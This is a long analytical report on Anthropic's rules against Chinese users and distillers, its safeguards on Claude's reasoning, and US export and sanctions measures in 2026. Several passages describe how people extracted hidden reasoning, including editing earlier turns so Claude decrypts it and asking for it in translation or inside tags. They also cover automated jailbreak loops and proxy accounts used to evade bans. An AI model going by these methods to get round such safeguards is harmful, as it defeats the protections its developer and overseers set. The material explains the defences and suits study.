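Under Anthropic's written rules, a person's access to Claude depends on residence rather than nationality. A Chinese citizen who lives in Toronto and pays for her own subscription may use Claude unless she works for an excluded company, while an American who lives in Shanghai may not.

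The reports from users don't show that Anthropic has quietly replaced this rule with a ban on Chinese nationals. If a Chinese passport were enough, the people who passed the check with one should have lost their accounts too. (Anthropic might simply not have got to them yet, but there is no evidence of that.)

A more likely explanation is that Anthropic treats nationality as a clue. If an account already looks like it might be used from China, a Chinese passport makes that more likely. This is statistically reasonable but hard on emigrants, who cannot do anything about their nationality. It could explain the ban in New Zealand, but the owner may also have been banned for opening the account in Russia before emigrating, or for a reason unrelated to Russia.

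Anthropic could resolve many of these cases by asking for proof of residence, such as a residence permit or a recent utility bill. According to its published instructions, it asks only for a photo ID and a selfie. Chinese citizens abroad are eligible for Claude, but they have no obvious way to prove it before a ban and can only appeal afterwards.

Nationality could also become a formal condition for access to some models, as it briefly was under the US export order in June. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic warns investors in its filing for the stock market listing that people of certain nationalities may need authorisation to access its technology, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone in June, but a company that already collects passports could comply with another such order without doing so.

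### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

The same filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), contains the only official figure for revenue from customers who violated its usage policies or commercial terms. Anthropic estimates that these customers accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate covers what they paid before Anthropic limited or ended their access.

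Anthropic added full third-quarter results in an amended filing on 2 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year and $16.956 billion for the third quarter. The sum, $33.242 billion, matches the total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). At 5% to 7% of that total, the flagged customers paid between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion. The interim accounts are unaudited, but any correction would likely affect this estimate by far less than the width of its range.

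袁 writes that Chinese users clearly contributed a considerable part of this money. They may well have, but the filing doesn't support any particular share, because Anthropic does not identify the customers or divide them by country. The estimate includes customers anywhere who broke any of the usage policies, such as fraudsters in the United States as well as resellers in China.

It is also unclear how many ordinary Chinese users the estimate includes. Business customers accept the regional policy in their commercial terms, so a Chinese-owned company would be counted once Anthropic had identified it. Personal subscribers agree to separate consumer terms, which the published accounts of the estimate don't mention. A programmer in Shanghai who broke only the rule on location might therefore not be counted.

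The 7% figure also excludes undetected customers, so revenue from China could be higher. The closest thing to a separate figure comes from an Anthropic executive, who said in September 2025 that the ownership rule would cost the company "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $1.382 billion, or about $5.5 billion a year. If the executive meant annual sales of $200 million to $300 million, Chinese-owned groups made up about 4% to 5% of revenue at that rate. Quarterly revenue has since grown twelvefold, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether sales to these groups grew as fast.

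### Customers who pay and cause harm

Anthropic loses a sale whenever it bans a paying customer. Because it records revenue as it provides the service, it earns six months of revenue from a reseller it catches after six months and none from one it stops at registration. The company therefore gains from catching resellers late, though it describes the delay as common in the industry, which is probably true.

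Some recent changes to Claude have made Chinese users wonder what Anthropic wants. 袁 reports that Claude now has a simplified Chinese interface, accepts the Chinese card network UnionPay, and lets customers select China as their billing region. People joked that Anthropic was luring them in to ban them. There are more ordinary explanations for the first two changes, since Singaporeans also read simplified Chinese and Chinese citizens abroad may pay with cards from home. But it is odd to offer China as a billing region if Anthropic regards Chinese cards as suspicious.

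The conflict is smaller than the revenue figure suggests, because rule-breakers also use computing capacity. In the third quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million and spent $5.0 billion on capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. When capacity is that scarce, banning a heavy user makes room for someone else. A subscription that a reseller shares among dozens of people may cost more to serve than it brings in. Anthropic gives up more when it bans an API customer who pays for every token.

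Much of the harm from abuse falls on other people and never appears in Anthropic's financial accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Criminals who also used Claude stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. A few subscription fees are trivial compared with this damage, and Anthropic would have to ban such users even if they paid well.

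Those cases justify banning spies and thieves, but they do little to justify closing the account of a programmer in Hangzhou who uses Claude to fix bugs. For that, Anthropic has to rely on its broader arguments about distillation and Chinese state pressure. The company is at least giving up revenue by applying the regional rule to people like him, although nobody can tell how much.

Anthropic says it strengthened its enforcement in August and September, shortly before it filed for the listing. It expects the share of revenue from rule-breakers to fall, but warns that some of them may return through new accounts. The reported share could also rise at first, because Anthropic can count only the customers it has caught.

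## Limits built into the models

A lab that loses an account can open another, so Anthropic also limits what its models will do or reveal, no matter who is using them. The limits also affect honest customers, and the loudest protest so far has come from AI researchers in the West.

### Fable 5's silent limit

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that classifiers would look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If they found one, the weaker Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and the user would see a notice.

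Anthropic mentioned a fourth limit only in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, quotes the passage in full. The limit applied to "frontier LLM development", the building of the most advanced language models, and Anthropic's examples included pretraining pipelines and the design of AI chips. Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's answers to these requests without telling users. It listed three ways to do this: changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal activations while it writes, and fine-tuning a small set of its parameters. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

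News reports confused the two kinds of limit. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, wrote that the classifiers "quietly" sent all the flagged subjects, including distillation, to Opus 4.8. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*, treated distillation as part of frontier model development. Anthropic, however, distinguished the new limit from those for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and wrote that under the new limit "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." So at launch, a user suspected of distillation got a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, while a user who wanted help with a training cluster got a secretly weakened answer from Fable 5.

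Chinese labs had reason to worry about both limits, since Alibaba had used Claude to build training infrastructure and produce training data. Anthropic already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models. It wrote that enforcing the ban inside the model would avoid helping the developers "most willing to violate these terms". It also wrote that it did not want to speed up rivals whose safeguards might not match their models' abilities.

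The critics, who included Nathan Lambert and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, objected partly because nobody could say where frontier development ends and ordinary AI research begins. The essayist asked friends who work on AI safety, and almost none could tell whether their own research would trigger the limit. Researchers can report a visible block that was made by mistake, which lets Anthropic correct the classifier. If the block is hidden, a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether Fable 5 failed or Anthropic weakened it.

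Secrecy has one practical advantage against automated jailbreak methods. Some of these methods try many versions of a prompt and use each block to decide what to change next, and a slightly worse answer gives them much less information than a block does. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites one such method, from the UK AI Security Institute, that worked against Anthropic's classifiers. But the author points out that this advantage would also justify silent limits on cyberattacks, where Anthropic had chosen to tell users.

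It is also unclear how long the labs would have been fooled. One reader of the essay expected them to recognise weakened answers within hours. Another doubted this, because a lab that had never seen Fable 5's best work on these tasks would have nothing to compare the answers with. But a lab could have compared them with Opus 4.8's answers and become suspicious whenever the older model did better.

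Anthropic dropped the secrecy on 11 June, a day before the government's export order led it to suspend Fable 5. It then openly sent requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8, as it did with the others. The restriction stayed but seems to have become less precise. A reader who cited Anthropic's developer account wrote that the change brought a much higher rate of false alarms, which the company hoped to reduce. The same reader had been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the maths in a machine learning paper, and its work was good enough that they would not have noticed the switch without the message.

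### Summaries in place of reasoning

Anthropic believes that distillers want Claude's reasoning more than its final answers, and it has tested how much the reasoning helps them. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the company's October account of its defences, 许 (2026) reports that a student model trained on full reasoning traces from Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A student model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

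The student trained on summaries therefore failed about 44% more often than the one trained on full traces (28.2% of problems against 19.6%). That is a useful handicap, but its size depends on the student's score before training. If the student started at 70%, the summaries barely improved its score, but if it started at 40%, they produced more than three-quarters of the improvement that full traces did.

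According to Anthropic's developer page *Thinking*, Claude's reasoning arrives in a "thinking block" before the answer. The block contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which only Anthropic can read, and sometimes a readable summary written by a different model. On Fable 5 and most other recent models, customers get a summary only if they ask for one. No setting returns the original reasoning in readable form.

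Customers pay for all the reasoning tokens even when they see none of them. They also lose a way to find out what went wrong, so if Claude Code deletes the wrong file, its owner may never learn why. *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* (McCanna) describes a user who opened his saved Claude Code sessions to read the reasoning and found only a string of 600 encrypted characters.

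Asking Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer doesn't reliably get round this. On several recent models, Anthropic may refuse such a request and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction". A developer whose app has always told Claude to show its complete thinking could therefore start seeing refusals without doing anything new.

### Preserved thinking

The encrypted copy also created a weakness. With each new message in a longer conversation, the customer's program resends the system prompt, the list of tools Claude may use, the earlier messages and the thinking blocks to Anthropic. Anthropic decrypts the blocks so that Claude can build on its earlier reasoning. In its help page *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic acknowledges that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a block.

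Anthropic responded with a change in Fable 5.1 that ties each reasoning block to the conversation that produced it. If the system prompt, the tools or any earlier message has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, so the request goes through but Claude no longer sees that reasoning. In both cases, no one can use the edited conversation to copy the reasoning.

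A model can read blocks from only some other models. Opus 5.5, for instance, cannot read reasoning from Fable 5.1. This stops a distiller from using a weaker model with fewer safeguards to extract a stronger model's reasoning. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block also works only in the account that created it or in a linked account, so a distiller who loses an account can no longer use its saved reasoning in the next one.

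Anthropic phased in the check on edited conversations. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic found the most distillation among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone. The exemption spared established customers some work, but it made older accounts more useful to a distiller who wanted Fable 5.1's reasoning.

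Many legitimate programs edit earlier turns. A coding agent that works for hours can produce a conversation too long for the model to handle, so the program replaces the oldest messages with a short summary. Anthropic calls this compaction and thinks it is the most likely reason developers will have to change their software. The check also affects programs that insert reminders into earlier messages or change Claude's tools during a task.

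Developers can let Anthropic's service do the compaction, or use a new feature for changing tools, but both were in beta when Anthropic described them. The quick fix is to drop the blocks, which Anthropic recommends only as a stopgap. Without them, Claude may have to work things out again, which can significantly increase the number of tokens the customer pays for.

Privacy also becomes harder to protect. The developer documentation, also called *Preserved thinking*, tells developers who delete a password or personal data from a conversation to remove every thinking block after the point where it first appeared. If a customer pastes a password into the third message of forty, a company that deletes it must also remove almost all of Claude's reasoning from that conversation.

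People who use Claude Code or the Claude website don't have to do anything, because Anthropic has adapted its own products. Companies that build their own software on Claude, including some whose coding tools compete with Claude Code, have to make the changes themselves. In return, their requests are cheaper and faster, because the API can reuse text it has already processed when a conversation is unedited.

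### The two-stage classifier

A copier can also try to persuade Claude to reveal its reasoning, which requires no editing. According to 许, Anthropic's classifiers have blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside special tags. The October system checks requests in two stages and covers Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5.

Anthropic had already built a two-stage system against jailbreaks, described in its *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. First, a small program called a probe examines Claude's internal activations during every exchange. This takes little extra computing because Claude produces them anyway. If an exchange looks suspicious, the probe passes it to a more powerful classifier. The system adds only about 1% to the computing required, since the more powerful classifier sees a small part of the traffic. The distillation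 classifier probably works in much the same way, although the published descriptions confirm only that it has two stages.

The first stage can tolerate some false alarms because the second stage checks every exchange it flags. As a hypothetical example, if the probe wrongly flags 2% of legitimate exchanges and the second classifier clears 95% of those, the combined error rate is 0.1%. A distillation request that the probe misses is harder to correct, because it never reaches the second stage.

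Anthropic reported a false-positive rate below 0.1%, a figure given in 许's article and in 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026). 袁 says it applies to detecting requests that show particular kinds of distillation. In the ordinary sense of the term, the system wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 legitimate requests, which does not mean that 99.9% of flagged requests come from distillers.

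Another invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose Claude receives 10 million legitimate requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 10,000. If distillers send a million requests that day and the classifier catches 90%, it correctly flags 900,000, and only about 1% of all flags are mistakes. If distillers send just 10,000 requests, it correctly flags 9,000, and more than half of all flags are mistakes. A flag is therefore weaker evidence against a user when distillation is rarer.

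Repeated alarms are much stronger evidence than a single one. At the same rates, 1,000 requests will set off an average of one false alarm if they come from a legitimate customer and 900 alarms if they come from a distiller. If the errors were independent, a legitimate customer would have about a one in nine million chance of setting off ten or more. But errors can share a cause, just like the signals behind account bans. A tutoring app that asks Claude to explain every step in a fixed format might trip the classifier repeatedly for the same harmless reason, so Anthropic would still need to look at what the app is for.

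许 reports that Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and that it closed some distillers' accounts less than two hours after they started. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Distillers therefore pay for these blocked attempts, but Anthropic acknowledges that honest customers also pay when a safeguard blocks their requests by mistake.

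### How well the defences work

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that "early evidence" suggests distillers are harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific claim that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

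The two ends of the range could affect a lab very differently. By Lambert's estimate of what Moonshot and MiniMax had collected by February, a 90% cut would have left them 15 to 40 billion tokens, still more than DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A 99% cut would have left them 1.5 to 4 billion, less than DeepSeek used. The comparison is rough because Lambert's estimate covers more than reasoning, but it suggests that a tenfold reduction would slow a large campaign without making it pointless.

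Anthropic can measure only the distillation it recognises. If some labs have become better at hiding it, their traffic will be missing from the count, and the fall will look larger than it was. A count of reasoning tokens also leaves out Claude's final answers and its grading, which the labs can still use.

Some evidence suggests that the limits on the strongest models helped. The one distillation case in Anthropic's September report was the only misuse described there that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. But Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months that the report covers, so misusers had little time to try it.

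The distillation case suggests that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, overstated the difficulty when he told Shen in June that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work. The fallback to Opus 4.8 was never a complete barrier, since distillers caught by the classifiers still received answers from a capable model.

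Labs have also got past some of Anthropic's defences, and they can turn to other companies' models. Anthropic writes that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of "leading US models", and 杨 links this to the development of GLM-5.3. A lab that collects from several companies can favour the least protected model that is good enough, which makes strong protection on any one model less effective. According to 许, Anthropic has therefore asked other developers, cloud platforms and companies that host models to build similar defences.

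Other AI companies may not be eager to act against distillers, because distillers pay. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and gave up a meaningful amount of revenue. The volume is believable, given the size of the Alibaba campaign alone. A company that does nothing keeps the money and avoids annoying the developers who use its models.

Anthropic published its methods in an article partly to persuade these companies that a defence is possible. According to 袁, less than four hours after the article appeared, a Chinese AI blogger remarked that Anthropic had also told ordinary users, to some extent, how to avoid a ban.

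## US law and government measures

Anthropic can ban accounts and limit its models without showing that anyone has broken the law. In July the Financial Times reported that the workarounds at Ant and ByteDance violated Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law. That is largely true of engineers who use Claude for ordinary work, but much less true of the labs that Anthropic accuses of distillation.

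### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

No American statute generally stops Chinese companies from using an American chatbot. The one exception was an export order that covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days in June 2026. Anthropic's contract does exclude Chinese-owned companies, so Ant breaks it if, for example, one of its engineers uses Claude through the company's Singapore account to fix a bug. Anthropic can then close the account and could in theory sue, though it would struggle to show what it lost by serving a paying customer.

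The claim about Chinese law is weaker. China requires international internet traffic to pass through approved channels, and police have occasionally fined people for using unapproved VPNs. A ByteDance engineer who used one to reach Claude may have broken that rule, although the rule isn't specific to Claude.

Distillers also break Anthropic's terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing models. It is less clear what else they violate. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Sokhansanj (2026) concludes that no branch of intellectual property law fits distillation well. Copyright protects Anthropic's software, but distillers never see the software. It protects Claude's answers only if a human contributed enough to count as their author. Patent law also fits poorly, because training on answers does not in itself copy a patented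 method.

Trade secret law looks more promising, since Anthropic keeps much about Claude secret, but Claude's ordinary replies are hardly secret because anyone with an account can get them. The nearest precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a trade secret claim proceed over the mass copying of life insurance quotes from a website. Sokhansanj thinks the case does not extend to distillation, because it concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of code.

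He accepts that the answer would change if distillers obtained Claude's full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. By October, Anthropic was counting the reasoning tokens that distillers had extracted. It also encrypts that reasoning, which could help it meet trade secret law's requirement that owners make reasonable efforts to keep their information secret. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger than it was in July, though it would still have to prove its account in court.

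### Fake accounts and stolen logins

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that liability under the act depends on whether people may enter a given part of a computer system, not on their reasons for entering. A customer who is allowed to use Claude therefore doesn't violate the act just by training a rival model on its answers.

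Once Anthropic has shut a lab out, however, Sokhansanj thinks the lab could face civil claims and even prosecution if it comes back through false accounts or proxies. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. Some of the campaigns Anthropic describes closely resemble that case because they used logins taken from real businesses. Paying with stolen cards is an even simpler case, because card fraud is a crime whatever the thief buys.

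The legal risk therefore depends heavily on how someone gained access to Claude. Ant's staff, who used a corporate account, face little risk. A ByteDance engineer with a personal subscription and a VPN faces somewhat more because he hides his location, and his risk would increase if he opened a new account after a ban. A transfer station that replaces its banned accounts every week faces more risk than its customers.

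Even a strong case might achieve little, because the defendants are in China, where an American court would have trouble enforcing a judgment. This helps explain why Anthropic and its allies in Congress have asked for sanctions.

### The export order of June 2026

The government's most drastic step that year was aimed at Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China,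 Russia or other countries of concern would get the models.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no quick way to tell Americans from foreigners, having asked only some users for a passport. People who used the models through a business customer were even harder to identify. If a law firm in Chicago builds an app on Fable 5, Anthropic can see the firm's account but not the nationality of the paralegal using the app. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that they might have to trace every internal tool and automated agent that could send a foreign employee's request to the models.

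Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply with the order, which it called a misunderstanding. According to the company, the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic wrote that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process set by statute.

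Some lawmakers had similar doubts. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. They asked whether the department had followed the required interagency and public notice procedures, whether other models had the same capability, and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first (Members of Congress, 2026).

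That day Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a source quoted in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Tech Policy Press noted that the exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. An Indian engineer at an American bank could therefore use Mythos 5 only if the bank was on the list. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Fortune (2026) reported that talks would continue over the weekend.

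The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 went only to American organisations the government had approved.

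### Whether using a model abroad is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. It had never before used one for a particular AI model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation concerns only a few countries, but the order also covered people from others, including Canadians and Danes.

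A more basic question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Claude. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The standard example is showing a foreign engineer the source code of a controlled program. A Claude user sees the model's answers but not its code or weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department took the view in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some in Congress think it lacks that power now.

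Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to a release, because a lab that collects enough of a model's answers can rebuild part of the model. Anthropic had objected to the order, but its own warnings about Chinese labs would support this argument. The Harvard Law Review essay counters it by comparing models with ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude that version. If the possibility of reconstruction isn't enough to bring ordinary software under the rules, it is hard to see why it should be enough for a model.

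On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. The order was no longer in force a week later, so the court had less reason to rule on it. The government could therefore issue such an order again, and Anthropic would again be unsure whether it had to obey.

### Nationality, location and ownership

The June order and Anthropic's own rules exclude different people. The order exempted US citizens and permanent residents, and treated a company as foreign if it was incorporated outside the United States. Anthropic's rules depend on where people are and who owns or controls their employer. The table applies both sets of restrictions to Fable 5.

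| User | Under the June order | Under Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian in Toronto with her own subscription | Barred | Allowed |
| Chinese citizen in California with a green card and her own subscription | Allowed | Allowed |
| American in California using the company account of a Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary | Allowed | Barred |
| American who lives in Shanghai | Unclear | Barred |

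The order also covered sending the models out of the United States, which may have included serving an American in Shanghai.

As the Delaware subsidiary shows, the order would have worked poorly against Chinese companies, which could have gotten around it by incorporating in the United States and hiring Americans. It kept out millions of Canadians and Europeans, whom Anthropic did not want to exclude.

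US chip controls are much closer to Anthropic's approach. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company in the world whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, a requirement that Commerce restated in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule applied the same idea to Claude. But it also excludes foreign startups owned by individuals in China, which the chip rule does not cover because they have no Chinese parent company.

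### The White House memorandum and the distillation bills

On 23 April 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent government departments a memorandum on distillation. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, but named no companies (Defense One, 2026). He promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences, and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable.

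Kratsios was more cautious about the results than the intelligence agencies were in September. Asia Times quoted him as writing that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He also called legitimate distillation a vital part of making open models. The State Department then sent a cable telling American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Neither document made distillation illegal or penalised anyone for it.

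Sponsors introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in the House on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. The bill would require the government to assess attempts to extract models, publish a list of those responsible, and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In the Senate, Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, proposed their own sanctions measure.

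In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, dated 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill and the government to put the accused labs on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the government had listed none of them for distillation by mid-October. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, but neither the House bill nor the Hagerty–Kim proposal was among them. Unless Congress passes the two proposals before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

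Hansen argues that the House bill would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. Sokhansanj accepts that sanctions are sometimes appropriate, but thinks they may work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation. He is more worried about laws that treat a model's answers as its maker's property, because these could also hurt American developers who distil lawfully. He wants the government to help AI companies find fraudulent accounts, and to study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities before taking stronger measures.

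His priorities fit the law better than the word "theft" in the bill's title does. The worst conduct in Anthropic's reports is fraud, which is already illegal. But studying the problem for a year would do nothing about labs beyond the reach of American courts, while a sanction would at least do them some harm. Sanctions would hurt Alibaba, which has a New York listing and foreign customers, more than a private lab that sells mainly in China.

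### Anthropic's lobbying

Anthropic has attached policy requests to most of its disclosures about China. It defended chip controls when it made its February accusations, and it requested penalties in its June letter about Alibaba. In May, while President Trump was visiting China, the company published a policy paper that described distillation as a major challenge.

In July, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, spoke at the Aspen Security Forum, where the company called for tighter export controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that he put the American lead at six to nine months and said the United States could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" without distillation. By these estimates, distillation accounted for roughly six to nine months of Chinese progress, comparing the low ends and the high ends of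 the two ranges.

Chhabra's estimate goes well beyond the public evidence. He also told the audience that Anthropic was closing accounts that facilitate distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week", which is not believable. Anthropic closed about 440,000 accounts a week worldwide for violations of every kind in the first half of 2026, and in October it put the number closed for distillation in the tens of thousands. Chhabra may have meant all closures, or included accounts that Anthropic blocked at registration.

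Critics in China see a commercial motive. The Fudan University article argues that American AI companies spend billions of dollars on training, fear that cheap distillation will destroy the return, and want the government to protect their position. It also alleges a double standard because the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This is a poor example because Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use, while Anthropic has not released Claude's.

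Anthropic came closest to answering the charge at Aspen, where Chhabra argued that the copying erodes a lead that matters for national security, regardless of who profits from it. As with the ownership rule, the commercial and security motives are compatible. Anthropic's commercial interest does not make its account records false, but it is a good reason to trust the company's descriptions of particular campaigns more than its estimates of how those campaigns affected the race between the US and China.

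Chip controls can limit the benefits of distillation because a lab needs advanced chips to train on Claude's replies, though not to send the requests. If distillation lets a lab get more out of each chip, limiting the chips becomes more important to anyone who wants to preserve the American lead. The controls do not address the fake accounts.

### The November chip rule and the defence bill

Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been able to rent them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as bringing remote use into line with the controls on physical shipments. The bureau runs export controls within the Commerce Department, but it noted, unusually, that the Treasury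 and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 reaches about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

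990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 points per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is small compared with the clusters of tens of thousands of chips used to train leading models. If an operator spreads chips over several buildings but links them to work as one, their scores are added together and counted against the threshold. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Chinese labs that train their models on rented chips abroad have the most to lose.

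The rule avoids the legal difficulty that surrounded the June order. It controls the sale of physical chips according to how the buyer will use them, so Commerce doesn't have to argue that remote access is an export. The rule also formally removed the category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had added to the control list. The government now had stricter rules for the chips that models run on but no standing category for models, five months after it treated two of Anthropic's models as too dangerous for foreigners.

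Congress was close to tightening curbs on chip sales to China. Supporters had been trying since July to add three bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval needed to include the three measures (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also backs all three.

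The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to such chips and give Congress 30 days to block licences for some other chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad, so officials can find smuggled ones. The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give their governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

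The defence bill had not become law by 5 December, although Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. If the three measures stay in it, Scott and Warren will have secured much of what Anthropic asked for on chips within six months of receiving its letter about Alibaba. The penalties for distillation that Anthropic requested in the letter had got no further than a House committee.

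## Cooperation with the US government and other US companies

Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5 on 30 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department lifted the order that had withdrawn it. To prevent a repeat, Anthropic proposed in the same post that AI companies agree on how to judge the severity of a jailbreak. It also offered the government earlier access to its models and said it would work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for companies that build the most advanced models.

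None of these proposals concerned China. The American labs' cooperation against Chinese copying began earlier and runs partly through a separate organisation, the Frontier Model Forum.

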